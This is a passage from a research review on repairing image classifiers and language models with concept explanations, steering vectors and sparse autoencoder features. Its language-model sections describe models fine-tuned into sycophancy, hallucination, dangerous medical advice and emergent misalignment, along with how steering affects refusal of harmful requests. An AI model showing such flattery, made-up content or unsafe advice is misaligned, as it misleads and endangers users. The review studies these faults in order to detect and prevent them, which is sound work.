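The pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues worked equally well on the grey patches (99.0% accuracy) but did not help with colour (0.1%) or texture (11.4%), which cover the digit itself. Adding a similar penalty to Concept Distillation raised its accuracy to 50.9% on colours and 56.6% on textures. These are large gains for networks that had never seen an exception during training, but about half the digits in unfamiliar colours were still misclassified, and the 63% accuracy on faces is not far above the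 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers present the lower TCAV scores as evidence of reduced bias. But the original colour network scored 0.52, close to the neutral value of 0.5, even though its accuracy on reversed colours shows that it relied almost completely on colour. After the repair, it scored 0.21, which is further from neutral. The score for grey patches barely changed while accuracy rose by 46 points. In this study, the accuracy tests are much better evidence than the scores.

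The teacher helped only if it had learned the concept. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on coloured digits. The student's accuracy was 40.5% when colour matched the digit in 5% of the teacher's training images, but 23.2% when it matched in 90%. With a teacher trained only on grey digits, accuracy was 23.6%. The last two results are worse than the 27.0% that the student reached without a teacher.

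For the faces, the choice of concept pictures hardly changed the result. Contrasting old people with young people, or either group with random images from the internet, gave 62.8% or 63%. The team interprets this as stability, but it could also mean that the gain doesn't depend much on the concept. Fine-tuning with an unrelated concept would show which interpretation is right.

Another experiment has a more useful control. The network had to separate a photograph into surface colours and lighting, so its estimate of surface colour should not change with the lighting. Fine-tuning with a penalty on such changes lowered the surface colour error from 0.066 to 0.052. Further training without the penalty instead raised the error to 0.080, so the improvement did not come from training for longer.

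### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning: rewarding the right parts

The penalties above require somebody to identify the unwanted feature. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, instead specify what a network should use and treat everything else in the image as suspect. They developed the method for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others.

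1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible attributes of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a vision-language model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in 30 pictures of the class. Attributes that it finds in fewer than 15% of them drop out. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes.
3. GroundedSAM outlines the remaining concepts in each training picture, and the outlines together form a mask.
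4. An attribution method for transformers, AttnLRP, computes a heat map with a relevance r between 0 and 1 for each patch, and fine-tuning changes the weights so that the heat map matches the mask.

The loss is 0.8 × (0.5 × L_in + 1.2 × L_out) + 0.2 × L_label. L_in is the average of −log r inside the mask, and L_out is the average of −log(1 − r) outside it, where r is a patch's relevance. A background patch with a relevance of 0.5 contributes a term of 0.69 to L_out, and one with a relevance of 0.1 contributes 0.11. L_label is low when the network gives a high probability to the class it already predicts, which keeps the classifier from collapsing while its heat maps change. No step uses hand-drawn masks, and fine-tuning takes only 1,500 pictures, three for each of the 500 classes.

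Heat maps match objects more closely after fine-tuning, as expected, because the loss acts on heat maps. The independent evidence is accuracy on photographs unlike the training data. ImageNet-A collects natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, ObjectNet varies the background and viewpoint, and SI-Score varies the object's position, size and angle. The most informative comparison is with a model fine-tuned using the same loss, but with outlines of the whole object in place of the concept masks. These are the results for one transformer, ViT-B.

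| Fine-tuning | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | SI-Score, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| Whole-object masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% | 46.8% |

Elisha and colleagues conclude that concepts give a significantly stronger signal than whole-object masks. On the difficult photographs, however, whole-object masks achieved 81% of the gain from concept masks on ImageNet-A and more than 90% on the other two datasets. Most of the improvement there came from training the network on where the object is, and concepts such as wings and beaks added little. Concepts made a clearer difference on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where concept masks raised accuracy by 1 point and whole-object masks lowered it by 1.3 points.

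On rotated objects, ViT-B also scored higher with the concept masks (52.2%) than with two earlier methods, the pixel penalty (44.8%) and RobustViT (51.7%), which aligns heat maps with whole objects.

Removing L_out from the loss lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, and removing L_label lowered it to 18.0%. Removing L_in, the only term that rewards attention to the concepts, left accuracy on ImageNet-A at 24.1% but lowered accuracy on artistic renderings of the classes from 36.3% to 34.4%. Using the true labels in L_label, instead of the network's own predictions, reduced the gain on ImageNet-A.

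Accuracy also improved on classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes with concepts and by 8.0 points for the other 500. This is a strong result for robustness, but it suggests that the individual concepts matter less, because the networks were not trained on the attributes of the second group. Learning to ignore backgrounds in general would explain both gains.

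The size of the improvement is uncertain because the results in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* are inconsistent. After fine-tuning, ViT-B's accuracy on ObjectNet is 54.3% in the main comparison, 12 points higher than in the comparison of masks. The supplement reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs, so chance can't account for the difference. Four quite different networks also finish within 0.4 points of each other on ObjectNet and within 0.3 on ImageNet-A in the main comparison, but they are much further apart in the comparison of trained and untrained classes.

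A more basic difficulty is that the method relies on a language model to choose which features count as proper. Elisha and colleagues mention water as legitimate support for "duck" and a branch for "lorikeet", but water is the spurious feature in Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs. Training with a mask that included water would teach a network to keep using the background. For medical or satellite images, Elisha and colleagues recommend lists from experts, since a general language model may not supply the right attributes.

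### Intervenability: training a network to accept corrections

Another kind of objective makes a network respond to concepts that a person has corrected. For example, if a network misses fluid in an X-ray, a doctor may want to enter this finding and get an updated prediction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduces a three-step procedure for making an existing network respond to such corrections.

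1. Probe: train a classifier to predict the concepts from the activations z, using a small set of pictures with concept labels.
2. Edit: find new activations z′ that minimise λ × (the probe's error on the doctor's values) + (the distance between z and z′).
3. Update: run the later layers on z′ to get the new prediction.

The second step looks for the smallest change to the activations that makes the probe agree with the doctor. With one concept and a linear probe, it moves the activations along the probe's weights. This is the same as steering along an ordinary CAV by a different distance for each picture, so any error in the CAV's direction carries over to the edit.

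Intervenability measures how much such edits help:

intervenability = average of [loss before the edit − loss after the edit]

If an edit raises the probability that the network gives the right answer from 0.4 to 0.7, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.36, a gain of 0.56. If an edit for another X-ray lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.7, the gain is −0.13. The intervenability over these two X-rays is the average of the two gains, 0.21.

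Laguna and colleagues also use the measure for training. They edit the activations towards the correct concept values and fine-tune the later layers to give the right label for the edited activations. The earlier layers do not change, so the probe stays valid.

Their most realistic test used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with 14 labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The networks predicted whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the other 13 labels served as concepts. Correcting the concepts improved the networks' predictions only after fine-tuning for intervenability. The fine-tuned networks benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models, which compute their predictions only from predicted concepts and need concept labels throughout training.

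The edits may have failed on the original networks because, as Laguna and colleagues suggest, those networks don't rely strongly on the 13 concepts, or because the probe's directions differ from the ones the networks use. The later success doesn't show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning trained the networks to respond to exactly these edits. The edits are also very informative in this task because the concepts and the answer come from the same reports. A doctor who enters "fluid" has practically told the network that there is a finding.

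How well the network predicts without any corrections is a more independent test. Fine-tuning for intervenability raised the AUC on MIMIC-CXR from 0.789 to 0.808. Two other ways of fine-tuning with the same labelled X-rays gave 0.785 and 0.773, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, also fell from 0.444 to 0.314. But a concept bottleneck built on top of the original network reached an AUC of 0.801 and a slightly better Brier score of 0.301, even though correcting its concepts had little or no benefit.

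On artificial data, fine-tuning still made corrections effective with as little as 0.5% of the original concept labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, GPT-3 proposed 143 concepts and a vision-language model labelled them. Corrections helped there too, although the AUC without corrections fell from 0.879 to 0.873.

### Labels, gains and costs

The table compares the five objectives. The gains are not on a common scale, because each study chose its own faults and test pictures.

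| Objective | Labels needed | What the loss penalises | Independent measure that improved | Cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel penalty | Marks on irrelevant pixels, for some pictures | Gradients at those pixels | Digits with random grey squares: 55% to about 96% | 0.6 points on average in the tests by Dreyer and colleagues |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact present or absent, for each example picture | Squared sensitivity along the artifact's direction | Pictures with the artifact: 53.7% to 72.4% on average | 1.8 points on average, at most 5.5 |
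| Concept Distillation | Sets of concept pictures, plus a suitable teacher | Alignment of a gradient with the CAV | Digits in reversed colours: 0.1% to 41.8% | Unknown from these tests, which all broke the training correlation |
| Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning | None by hand | Relevance outside the concept masks, and lack of it inside | ImageNet-A: 16.1% to 26.1% for ViT-B | None for ViT-B, which gained 1 point |
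| Intervenability | Concept labels for a small set of pictures | Errors after someone has corrected the concepts | AUC on chest X-rays without corrections: 0.789 to 0.808 | None on chest X-rays, 0.006 of AUC on CIFAR-10 |

The pixel penalty is the nearest there is to a common baseline, since three of the later studies used it. It matched or nearly matched the newer methods on grey patches and collars, which occupy distinct areas of the image, but failed on brightness, colour and texture. An engineer who can draw a box around the fault may therefore not need a concept direction. For a fault spread over the whole image, RR-ClArC has the best support, because it has been compared with ordinary fine-tuning on three network designs and its gains depend on the quality of the direction. Those comparisons can also show whether a network has learned to satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour,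 which a lower sensitivity or a cleaner heat map would not reveal.

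## Acting on concept explanations in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes activations for each token so far, uses them to give every possible next token a probability, picks one and repeats. A concept in a language model can be a topic such as baseball, a tone such as politeness or a disposition such as flattery. An engineer can judge a repair to an image classifier by counting correct labels, because the classifier gives one answer per picture. An open-ended request to a language model has no single correct answer, so researchers often have another language model grade the results.

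### Directions for topics and dispositions

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. To find a direction for a behaviour, the researchers use some prompts that ask the model to show it and others that ask the model to avoid it, then subtract the average activations for the second group from the average for the first. They steer along this direction at one layer while the model writes.

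This is the difference of averages that Pahde and colleagues recommend for images, and it has the same weakness. If the flattering answers are also longer, the direction partly represents length. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, collecting both groups of answers from the same neutral questions. This keeps the topic constant, but the answers can still differ in length or mood.

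Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without contrasting prompts, as they do for images. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer with an SAE by fixing one feature at a chosen value α for every token. Because the SAE rebuilds activations by adding up its features, this amounts to

a′ = a + (α − z)d

where a stands for the token's activations, z for the feature's current value and d for its direction. If the baseball feature has a value of 20 on one token and 0 on the next, setting it to 300 adds 280 units of d to the first and 300 to the second. The other features keep their values in the sum, and so does the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild.

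### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used SAE features to repair a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A CAV for gender would be useless because the labels "female" and "nurse" divide these biographies identically, so any penalty along its direction would also remove what the classifier has learned about nursing. An SAE does not use these labels, so it can have one feature for the word "she" and another for hospital work.

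The classifier was a linear one that took its inputs from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's performance on the training biographies, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person read the passages where each of these features is most active, look at which words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
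3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biographies.

The first step can be done exactly by setting each feature to zero in turn and running the network again, but this takes too long with so many features. Marks and colleagues instead estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the feature's value by a gradient averaged over ten points between its current value and zero. The averaging helps when a score levels off, as the zebra score does once stripes reach a level of 1. For a photograph with a stripe level of 3, the gradient at that level is zero, so using it alone would give an estimated effect of zero. At the points 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, the gradient is 1 four times and 0 six times. The average is 0.4, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, compared with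 a true effect of −1.

This step selected 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender (counting "nurse" as female), so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
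|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced biographies, although it never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The further training used the same data that had caused the fault, so the improvement must depend on removing the features first. Accuracy on the balanced biographies is an independent measure, because computing it doesn't involve the SAE.

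Marks and colleagues wanted to repeat the procedure with single neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neurons in the table are instead the 55 with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Although using the balanced data to choose them was an advantage, removing these neurons helped much less than removing the 55 features. Part of the reason may be that 55 neurons account for less of the model's behavior than 55 features. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features and other SAE components accounted for most of Pythia's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

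The comparison did not include a classifier with features removed at random. Removing 55 random features out of the 67 would probably have damaged the classifier's ability to predict profession too, but without that test it's unclear how much of the gain depended on the judgements. The people who made the judgements had also planted the fault, so they knew that gender was a likely cause. SHIFT can remove only what the SAE represents, and these SAEs did not capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

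### Persona vectors and preventative steering

SHIFT repairs an existing fault, but engineers may instead want to prevent a chatbot from picking up a bad trait during fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and a method called preventative steering. Surprisingly, this method adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

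A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activations are at position 1 along the sycophancy vector, and its new training answers are flattering enough to require position 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4 units. If an engineer adds 3 units of the vector throughout fine-tuning, the weights have to supply only 1. When the engineer removes the vector, the model is at position 2 instead of 5. A-ClArC also adds an unwanted direction during training, but only at random.

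Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three chatbots. They fine-tuned each one on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, both without steering and with several strengths of steering. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' scores for the two traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the trait scores with the strongest steering and attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

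| Model | Trait | Trait score, strongest steering | HarmBench, no steering | HarmBench, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

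Preventative steering clearly reduced sycophancy in Llama but barely reduced hallucination. It had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering increased, and the text remained coherent.

The hallucination vector affected the refusal of harmful requests much more than it affected hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at low steering strengths, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. The vector may also represent something about refusal. Alternatively, fine-tuning on hallucinated answers may have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented part of this damage. The second explanation has some support, because attack success without steering was 61.0% for Llama after training on hallucinated answers but only 8.2% after training on sycophantic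 ones. Tang and colleagues did not try adding a random vector of the same length during fine-tuning, which would help to show whether the direction mattered at all.

The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and depended on the test. The larger Qwen model showed no overall change on HarmBench, but the share of unsafe requests it answered on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. An engineer who checked only MMLU, coherence and sycophancy would have missed this increase. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

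They also subtracted the vectors from the original chatbots, without fine-tuning, while the chatbots wrote their answers. This brought both traits below 6% in every model, usually with little loss of coherence, although coherence fell to 40% for hallucination in Llama. The result does not show that subtraction is better than preventative steering, because the original chatbots had much less of either trait to suppress.

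### AxBench: steering against simply asking

You can get a chatbot to talk about baseball by asking it to, so *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from an existing list of SAE features that a language model had labelled. Another language model wrote 72 example answers containing each concept.

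For the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the answers to ten unrelated instructions. Half of the instructions served to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

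An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, as happens when a model only repeats "baseball". In the detection test, each method had to recognise text containing the concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
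| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the example answers | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear classifier, as for a CAV | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, especially on the larger model. ReFT-r1, the best method that steers along a single direction, came close to prompting only on the smaller model.

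The table also supports two earlier points about concept directions. The linear classifier and the difference of averages detected concepts equally well, but the difference of averages steered more than twice as well. This fits Pahde and colleagues' results for images. For SAEs, choosing the feature that best recognised the examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A feature can therefore be a good sign that text is about baseball without making the model write about baseball.

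An explanation can be correct even if prompting changes the model's behaviour more effectively, since a prompt can work without identifying the activations responsible. The low SAE score is more relevant to whether the explanations are correct, because strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the failure to the labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas.

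Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation with better labels. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They kept the 50 best matches from each website and chose a separate steering strength for every feature. On several websites, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

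The comparison with LoRA makes SAEs look better than it should, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that prompting also did better on their own labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand, and LoRA might have improved too. Two other results support their argument better. When they picked 100 features at random and kept their old labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. With the new labels, features scored almost as high as prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. The causal test they used to choose features contributed little, so most of the gain seems to come from matching features with tags. That is encouraging for SAEs as explanations, although it applies to the best-matched features, not typical ones.

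Because prompting works well, explanations could be used to improve prompts. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) does this with ConceptX, which doesn't need access to activations. ConceptX replaces different combinations of the meaningful words in a prompt, for example with neutral alternatives, and records how close the answers are to a target such as "positive sentiment". A word's importance is the average closeness when the word is present minus the average when it's absent. Editing the most important words shifted the sentiment of answers by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits, so about half of the shift would have occurred without the explanation. When the same approach was applied to prompts designed to get harmful answers, their success rate fell from 0.463 to 0.242, but some methods that only add safety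 instructions to the prompt did better.

### Mapping what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning can change many behaviours at once, and an engineer who finds a new fault will want to know which concepts changed with it. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues fine-tuned copies of LLaVA, a model that writes text about pictures, to focus more on places, colours or sentiments. They compared the concepts in the model before and after fine-tuning in four steps.

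1. Choose a word such as "bus", collect pictures whose captions contain it, and record both models' activations.
2. Sort each model's activations into 20 clusters. The average of each cluster is a concept.
3. Name each concept using its most typical pictures and the words that its direction makes most likely.
4. Match each original concept with the most similar one in the fine-tuned model.

Some concepts changed only slightly. For instance, after the fine-tuning on places, one concept for "bus" kept the word "street" and gained related words. Other concepts changed so much that they shared few words with their closest match.

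The researchers then tried to predict the fine-tuned concepts. To each original concept, they added the average change in the activations of its pictures. The shifted concepts usually shared more words with the fine-tuned concepts than the original concepts did. The prediction worked better when the pictures in a cluster had all shifted in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the fine-tuning on colours).

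This test is weaker than it seems. Each concept is the average of a cluster's activations before fine-tuning, so adding the average shift gives the average activation for the same pictures after fine-tuning. The match is good if the fine-tuned model still groups those pictures together. A good match doesn't show that adding the shift to the original model would make it write like the fine-tuned one.

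Khayatan and colleagues also steered models using the differences between concepts. LLaVA had used a gendered word such as "man" or "woman" in 794 captions. Steering along one average direction made 232 of them neutral, while moving each concept to its closest neutral counterpart made 632 neutral. The second approach also made more captions neutral for two other models (315 rather than 237, and 300 rather than 134). Knowing the individual concepts therefore helped to control the wording, but these counts don't measure whether the models had been guessing people's gender wrongly or whether the new captions were otherwise accurate.

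Accuracy matters because steering can make a model give an answer regardless of the picture. Steering LLaVA from "yes" to "no" produced 828 more "no" answers and lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 90.8% to 69.0%. Its accuracy on other types of question fell by about 2 points.

### Suppressed concepts and a control fine-tuning

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that explaining a behavioural change requires both the earlier and the later model. To illustrate this, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, such as telling people with worrying symptoms to wait. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 93 descriptions of emergencies and counted how often each recommended urgent care. The original model did so in 29.0% of cases, and fine-tuning lowered this share by between 8.6 and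 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

The team also ran a control fine-tuning that was identical except that the medical advice was correct. It did not significantly change how often the model recommended urgent care, which rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning on medical text would have had the same effect. Taparia and colleagues' tiger experiment lacked this kind of control.

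To find where the change took place, the researchers compared the two models' activations layer by layer and found the largest difference at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model while it generated text raised its recommendations of urgent care by 11.8 points. Copying activations at an early layer had no significant effect, and neither did making the same change at the third-to-last layer of the control model. Conversely, copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the original lowered its recommendations by 18.3 points. These results are good evidence that the third-to-last layer carries much of the change, but copying a whole layer does not identify a concept.

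Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one SAE on the activations of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so that each feature had the same meaning in both. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed. Eight of the top 20 had become weaker, including one for confusion and mood symptoms and one for acute injuries, burns and poisoning. None of these eight were among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who inspected only those 20 would have missed them.

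This is partly a result of the ranking method, because a list of the most active features leaves out features that have become weak. Even so, a model that gives dangerous advice may have stopped responding to signs of an emergency, and a list of the concepts it now uses can't show that. Explanations that score words have the same problem. For one question about a headache, the fine-tuned model's explanation highlighted "headache", but subtracting the original model's explanation showed that "mild" had gained the most influence.

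The names of the features are less certain. The researchers labelled each one by reading the ten prompts that activated it most. One feature that became stronger was labelled "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies", which sounds very similar to the suppressed feature for injuries and poisoning. The team also steered the model towards safer advice, but they used a direction from a classifier that separated the two models' answers rather than these features. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the suppressed features caused the bad advice.

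### Finding the features behind a change

A feature can change a lot without causing the change in behaviour. *MoRFI* (2026) compares two versions of a language model and steers SAE features to restore accuracy that the later version has lost. Ranking features by the difference in their average activation was a poor guide to which ones to steer. Most of the features that ranked highly but were rejected by MoRFI's own method did not improve accuracy, and five of the twelve features that MoRFI selected were missing from the top of the ranking. Steering the selected features raised accuracy by 21.2% on average on test questions that were not used to set the steering strength.

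The best steering also raised features well above their levels in the earlier version. For example, if a feature's activation had fallen from 10 to 4, the best setting might be 20. Steering can therefore repair a behaviour without restoring the activations that originally produced it.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests candidate features on both the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. The method learns features from the activations of both versions together and selects the three that differ most between them. It then adds or subtracts each feature's direction while the models answer unrelated questions such as "What is on your mind?". If adding the direction makes the original model show the fine-tuned model's new behaviour, the original model already had the ability and fine-tuning only brought it out.

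*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a stricter version of this test to look for the causes of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. A feature passes only if adding its direction to the original model produces the bad behaviour and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduces that behaviour. The addition requirement helps because subtracting a direction might reduce harmful answers merely by making the text incoherent, whereas adding an arbitrary direction to the original model is unlikely to produce fluent harmful advice. *BLOCK-EM* then repairs the model with further training that blocks the features that pass, so that the model cannot learn the bad behaviour through them.

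## Whether people find and repair faults with explanations

*BLOCK-EM* could test features automatically because the behaviour to be removed was already known. An engineer who takes over a trained classifier usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. An explanation is useful to this engineer if it helps them find or repair a fault that would otherwise have remained. Opinion surveys, such as the one Taparia and colleagues conducted with 19 engineers, can't establish whether it does.

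### Four ways to measure usefulness

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, describe four tasks that researchers have used instead.

1. Spot the fault. People see a faulty network's predictions with explanations, while a control group sees only the predictions. The researchers record whether people can name the wrong reason behind the predictions and whether they would trust the network.
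2. Choose between two networks. Both are about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but only one has a fault. The measure is how often people prefer the other one.
3. Repair the fault. People mark features that the network should not use, the researchers disable those features or retrain the network, and the measure is the change in test performance.
4. Find bad training data. The researchers corrupt some training examples, for instance by flipping 10% of the labels, and count how many of them the explanations help to uncover.

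A person can pick the better of two networks on a vague suspicion, without being able to name the fault. A repair can also work for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as happened with HINT in visual question answering.

All four tasks require a known fault, so researchers usually plant one. Idahl and colleagues recommend faults that look natural. Earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which made sentences so odd that people could spot the trick without an explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they measured its accuracy on test reviews containing "movie", which was 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

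This example also shows why many studies overstate the usefulness of explanations. They show people only examples affected by the fault, but finding those examples is the hardest part of the search. Here, fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained "movie", and an explanation of any other review can't reveal the fault. Someone who inspects 20 random reviews has at most a 49% chance of seeing one that contains the word.

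If people fail at a task, the explanation may lack the information they need, or they may have trouble reading it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates these possibilities with simulated users. Each simulated user is a machine-learning model trained on the information that participants would see, and the test is how accurately it answers the participants' questions. One task is to detect whether a network's training data contained a systematic error. When simulated users did clearly better with one explanation than with another, people did too. But simulated users don't have human biases, so their success doesn't guarantee that people will succeed.

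### Fifty-four quality testers

In 2020, alongside the experiments in which heat maps gave weight to planted sky and bamboo backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of whether people would act on such maps. They asked 54 participants to play quality testers at an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs from four breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and heat maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

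Participants gave a network without faults median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with three kinds of heat map. They gave a network trained on wrongly labelled examples 1, 2 and 1. They also rejected a network whose last layer had been reset to random weights, and one that was tested on breeds absent from its training data. For all three of these networks, participants mostly relied on the predictions, which were visibly wrong.

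The network with the spurious feature received medians of 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. For every kind of heat map, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they did not treat this as decisive. This matters because such a network's predictions may not reveal the fault. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants could judge the predictions because they were familiar with dogs. People who can't read an X-ray might rely more on the heat maps.

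The heat maps would not have helped with the other faults. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the correct labels (similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). Several heat map methods also produced nearly unchanged maps after they replaced the weights of the network's later layers with random numbers.

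### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 study tested heat maps on faults that the researchers already knew about. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods, including TCAV, for cases where the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. For each faulty network, they added a feature to one class in the training data: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

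To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they defined a spurious score:

spurious score = P(network predicts class j after the feature is added | it did not predict class j before)

Here j is the class that had the feature during training. Suppose a network assigns 400 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If pasting the tag onto them changes 360 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 360/400 = 0.9. The team called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The score is an independent measure because it depends only on how the network's predictions change, but it works only for a feature that somebody already suspects and can add to a picture.

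The researchers then compared explanations of faulty and normal networks. When a network relied on the tag, its heat maps of tagged hand X-rays had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. With blur, the similarities were only 0.13 to 0.21. The heat maps also gave false alarms. For normal networks, which ignored the tag, maps of tagged hand X-rays still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map. For dogs, one method's maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). An engineer who suspected the tag would have seen apparent confirmation whether or not the network relied on it.

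To imitate an engineer who suspects nothing, the team compared heat maps of untagged images from faulty and normal networks. They conclude that these maps don't indicate the fault, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Two normal networks might differ just as much, but the researchers don't report a figure for such a pair. In any case, an engineer with only one network has no normal one for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

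TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it was poor at detecting the blur even when they tested for it. It was less prone to false positives than the heat maps, since its results did not suggest that normal networks relied on the planted features.

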